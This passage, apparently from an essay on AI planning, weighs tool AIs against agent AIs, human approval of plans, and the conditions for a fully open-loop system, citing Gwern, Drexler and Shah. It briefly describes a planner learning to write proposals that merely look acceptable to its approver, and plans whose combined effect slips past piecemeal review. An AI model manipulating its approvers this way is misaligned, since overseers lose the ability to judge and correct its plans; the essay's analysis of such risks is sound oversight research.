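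Someone also has to decide what the barge does while it waits for an answer. Grüne and colleagues deal with a similar delay when a controller sends commands over an unreliable network. The controller sends the whole planned sequence, and the machine stores it. If the next message is late, the machine continues with the stored actions, up to a fixed maximum. An owner could handle a late approval the same way, by limiting how many approved steps the barge may run before it has to moor.

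Someone who approves plans one at a time can miss their combined effect. If a purchasing system proposes an order 10% larger than the last one every week, each proposal may look reasonable, but after 52 weeks the order will be about 142 times its original size. The approver needs to see the earlier orders as well, or set a limit on the total.

The approver's answers are also observations, and a planner that sees which proposals people accept can learn to write proposals that look acceptable, whether or not they are good. Drexler proposed removing the incentive to manipulate clients by scoring advice only on its results once accepted. In repeated planning, that also requires keeping the record of past approvals from influencing how the planner presents its next proposal.

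Google Maps, Karnofsky's original example of a tool, already plans in rounds. As *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out, so many drivers follow its routes that they change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. No one has approved this combined effect, since each driver approves only their own route. The app then uses the new traffic data to calculate the next routes.

### Do people want tools or agents?

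In the same essay, Gwern Branwen argues that people will keep moving from tools to agents, partly because a person in the loop limits a system's speed. The owner gains more by removing that person as the software gets faster. Suppose a trading system spends one second calculating and one second waiting for approval. Infinitely fast software could only double the system's speed. But if the calculation takes a thousandth of a second, removing the wait for approval makes the system about a thousand times faster.

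The approver may also come to contribute less. Gwern describes chess played by teams of people and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, people mostly chose between moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including slips of the mouse. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, whereas a person who approves a company's plans may know things about its aims that the software doesn't.

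Gwern also argues that acting helps a system learn. Suppose a blockage lies somewhere in a pipe with 1,024 sections, and opening a joint shows whether water has got that far. A fixed plan that has to work for every position must open all 1,023 joints, while a plan that uses each result to choose the next joint needs to open only ten. He gives many examples of this kind, including medical trials that can stop early when the results are clear. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

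He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can act as a tool by doing nothing except communicate, so its extra options can't make it worse. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when not to act. The proof is about task performance and doesn't show that an agent is as safe as a tool, because an agent has to decide against actions that a tool can't take.

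*Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AI companies are trying to build agents because agents make business sense and users want them, and that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents.

Drexler replies that people pay for services, such as a translation, a spacecraft design or a drive across town, none of which requires an agent with open-ended aims. Rohin Shah, who summarised Drexler's report, defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler expects AI to take direct control where speed is critical, as in missile guidance and financial trading. He thinks that quality matters more than speed in strategy, and that an AI that could make excellent decisions could also offer people excellent options. A person in a hurry could choose quickly from them. Organisations normally revise their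 long-term strategies, so this would be a form of repeated planning in which a person chooses in every round.

Shah doubts that bounded services would stay competitive. He thinks the history of deep learning shows that a system trained on a whole task tends to beat one assembled from parts, and he expects a single agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once somebody can build such an agent. In the comments, Wei Dai suggests a quicker way to get one, which is to remove whatever makes a planning service write for human readers and have it write plans for machines to carry out directly. Shah replies that any dangerous subgoals would then belong to the plan and not to the service. This seems easier to deal with to him, though he admits he can't really say why.

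The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Most of Gwern's evidence shows that feedback is valuable, and a bounded service can use as much feedback as its task requires. Missile guidance, Drexler's example, is closed-loop from launch to impact. So his reply gives a reason to think that people could do without open-ended agents, but not without feedback.

### Keeping the whole system open-loop

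A system that is open-loop as a whole has to meet conditions on its plan language, its actions and its use of the planner. The owner first has to decide what counts as an action, and the executor has to follow the plan as written. Then:

- No observation may change the plan's actions, their arguments or timing, or where the plan stops.
- Every permitted action must end by a known time, leave no new process running and leave the settings of existing ones alone. None of its arguments may be instructions that a person or program will follow. Any feedback inside it may measure and change only what the owner has listed.
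- The planner may run only once for the job, and nothing that anyone learns after the first action may lead to further actions for that job.

Dropping any one of them is enough to bring the feedback back, as three versions of the sprinkler show:

| Missing limit | How the sprinkler gets its feedback |
|---|---|
| plan language | the plan tests the soil every morning |
| actions | a fixed plan schedules a script that tests the soil every morning |
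| repeated planning | the planner writes a new fixed plan every morning, using the latest soil reading |

All three sprinklers could water on exactly the same mornings.

The limit on repeated planning is probably the hardest to enforce, because people break it without noticing. An owner who sees a brown lawn and asks for a new watering schedule has closed the loop. Owners may well want to allow this, but the system is then a slow closed-loop system that includes a person.

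These conditions rule out any task in which small errors grow by themselves, such as balancing a broom on a fingertip. Suppose the broom's error doubles every tenth of a second. An uncertainty of one millimetre in its starting position would grow to about a metre after one second, even with a perfect model and no wind. One yes-or-no reading can at best halve the uncertainty, so the controller needs at least one bit every tenth of a second to keep the uncertainty from growing.

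Control theorists call the general result the data-rate theorem. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes it for linear systems without noise. The minimum feedback rate is the sum of the logarithms of the system's unstable eigenvalues, where eigenvalues are its growth factors. For a single error that doubles at each step, that is log₂ 2 = 1 bit per step. Touchette and Lloyd's result limits how much a bit of feedback can add, while this theorem gives the least feedback that can work at all. An open-loop system gets no feedback, so it can't balance the broom however good its planner is.

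*How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to sensors. No controller can keep a system stable unless its sensors can provide information about the unstable part at a certain minimum rate. Errors that die out by themselves need no feedback. For example, a broom hanging from a hook returns to its place after a push. A designer can therefore sometimes change the equipment instead of adding a sensor.

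The conditions also rule out finding an unknown fault with only a few tests, adjusting a patient's dose to the response, negotiating a price, and beating an opponent who chooses at random after the plan is final. They allow keeping a room at a steady temperature in changeable weather only if the thermostat counts as part of one action.

An open-loop system can still print a book, set off fireworks in time with recorded music or run a long calculation on fixed data. It can also bake a cake for forty minutes at 180 degrees, although the oven's thermostat uses feedback to hold that temperature.
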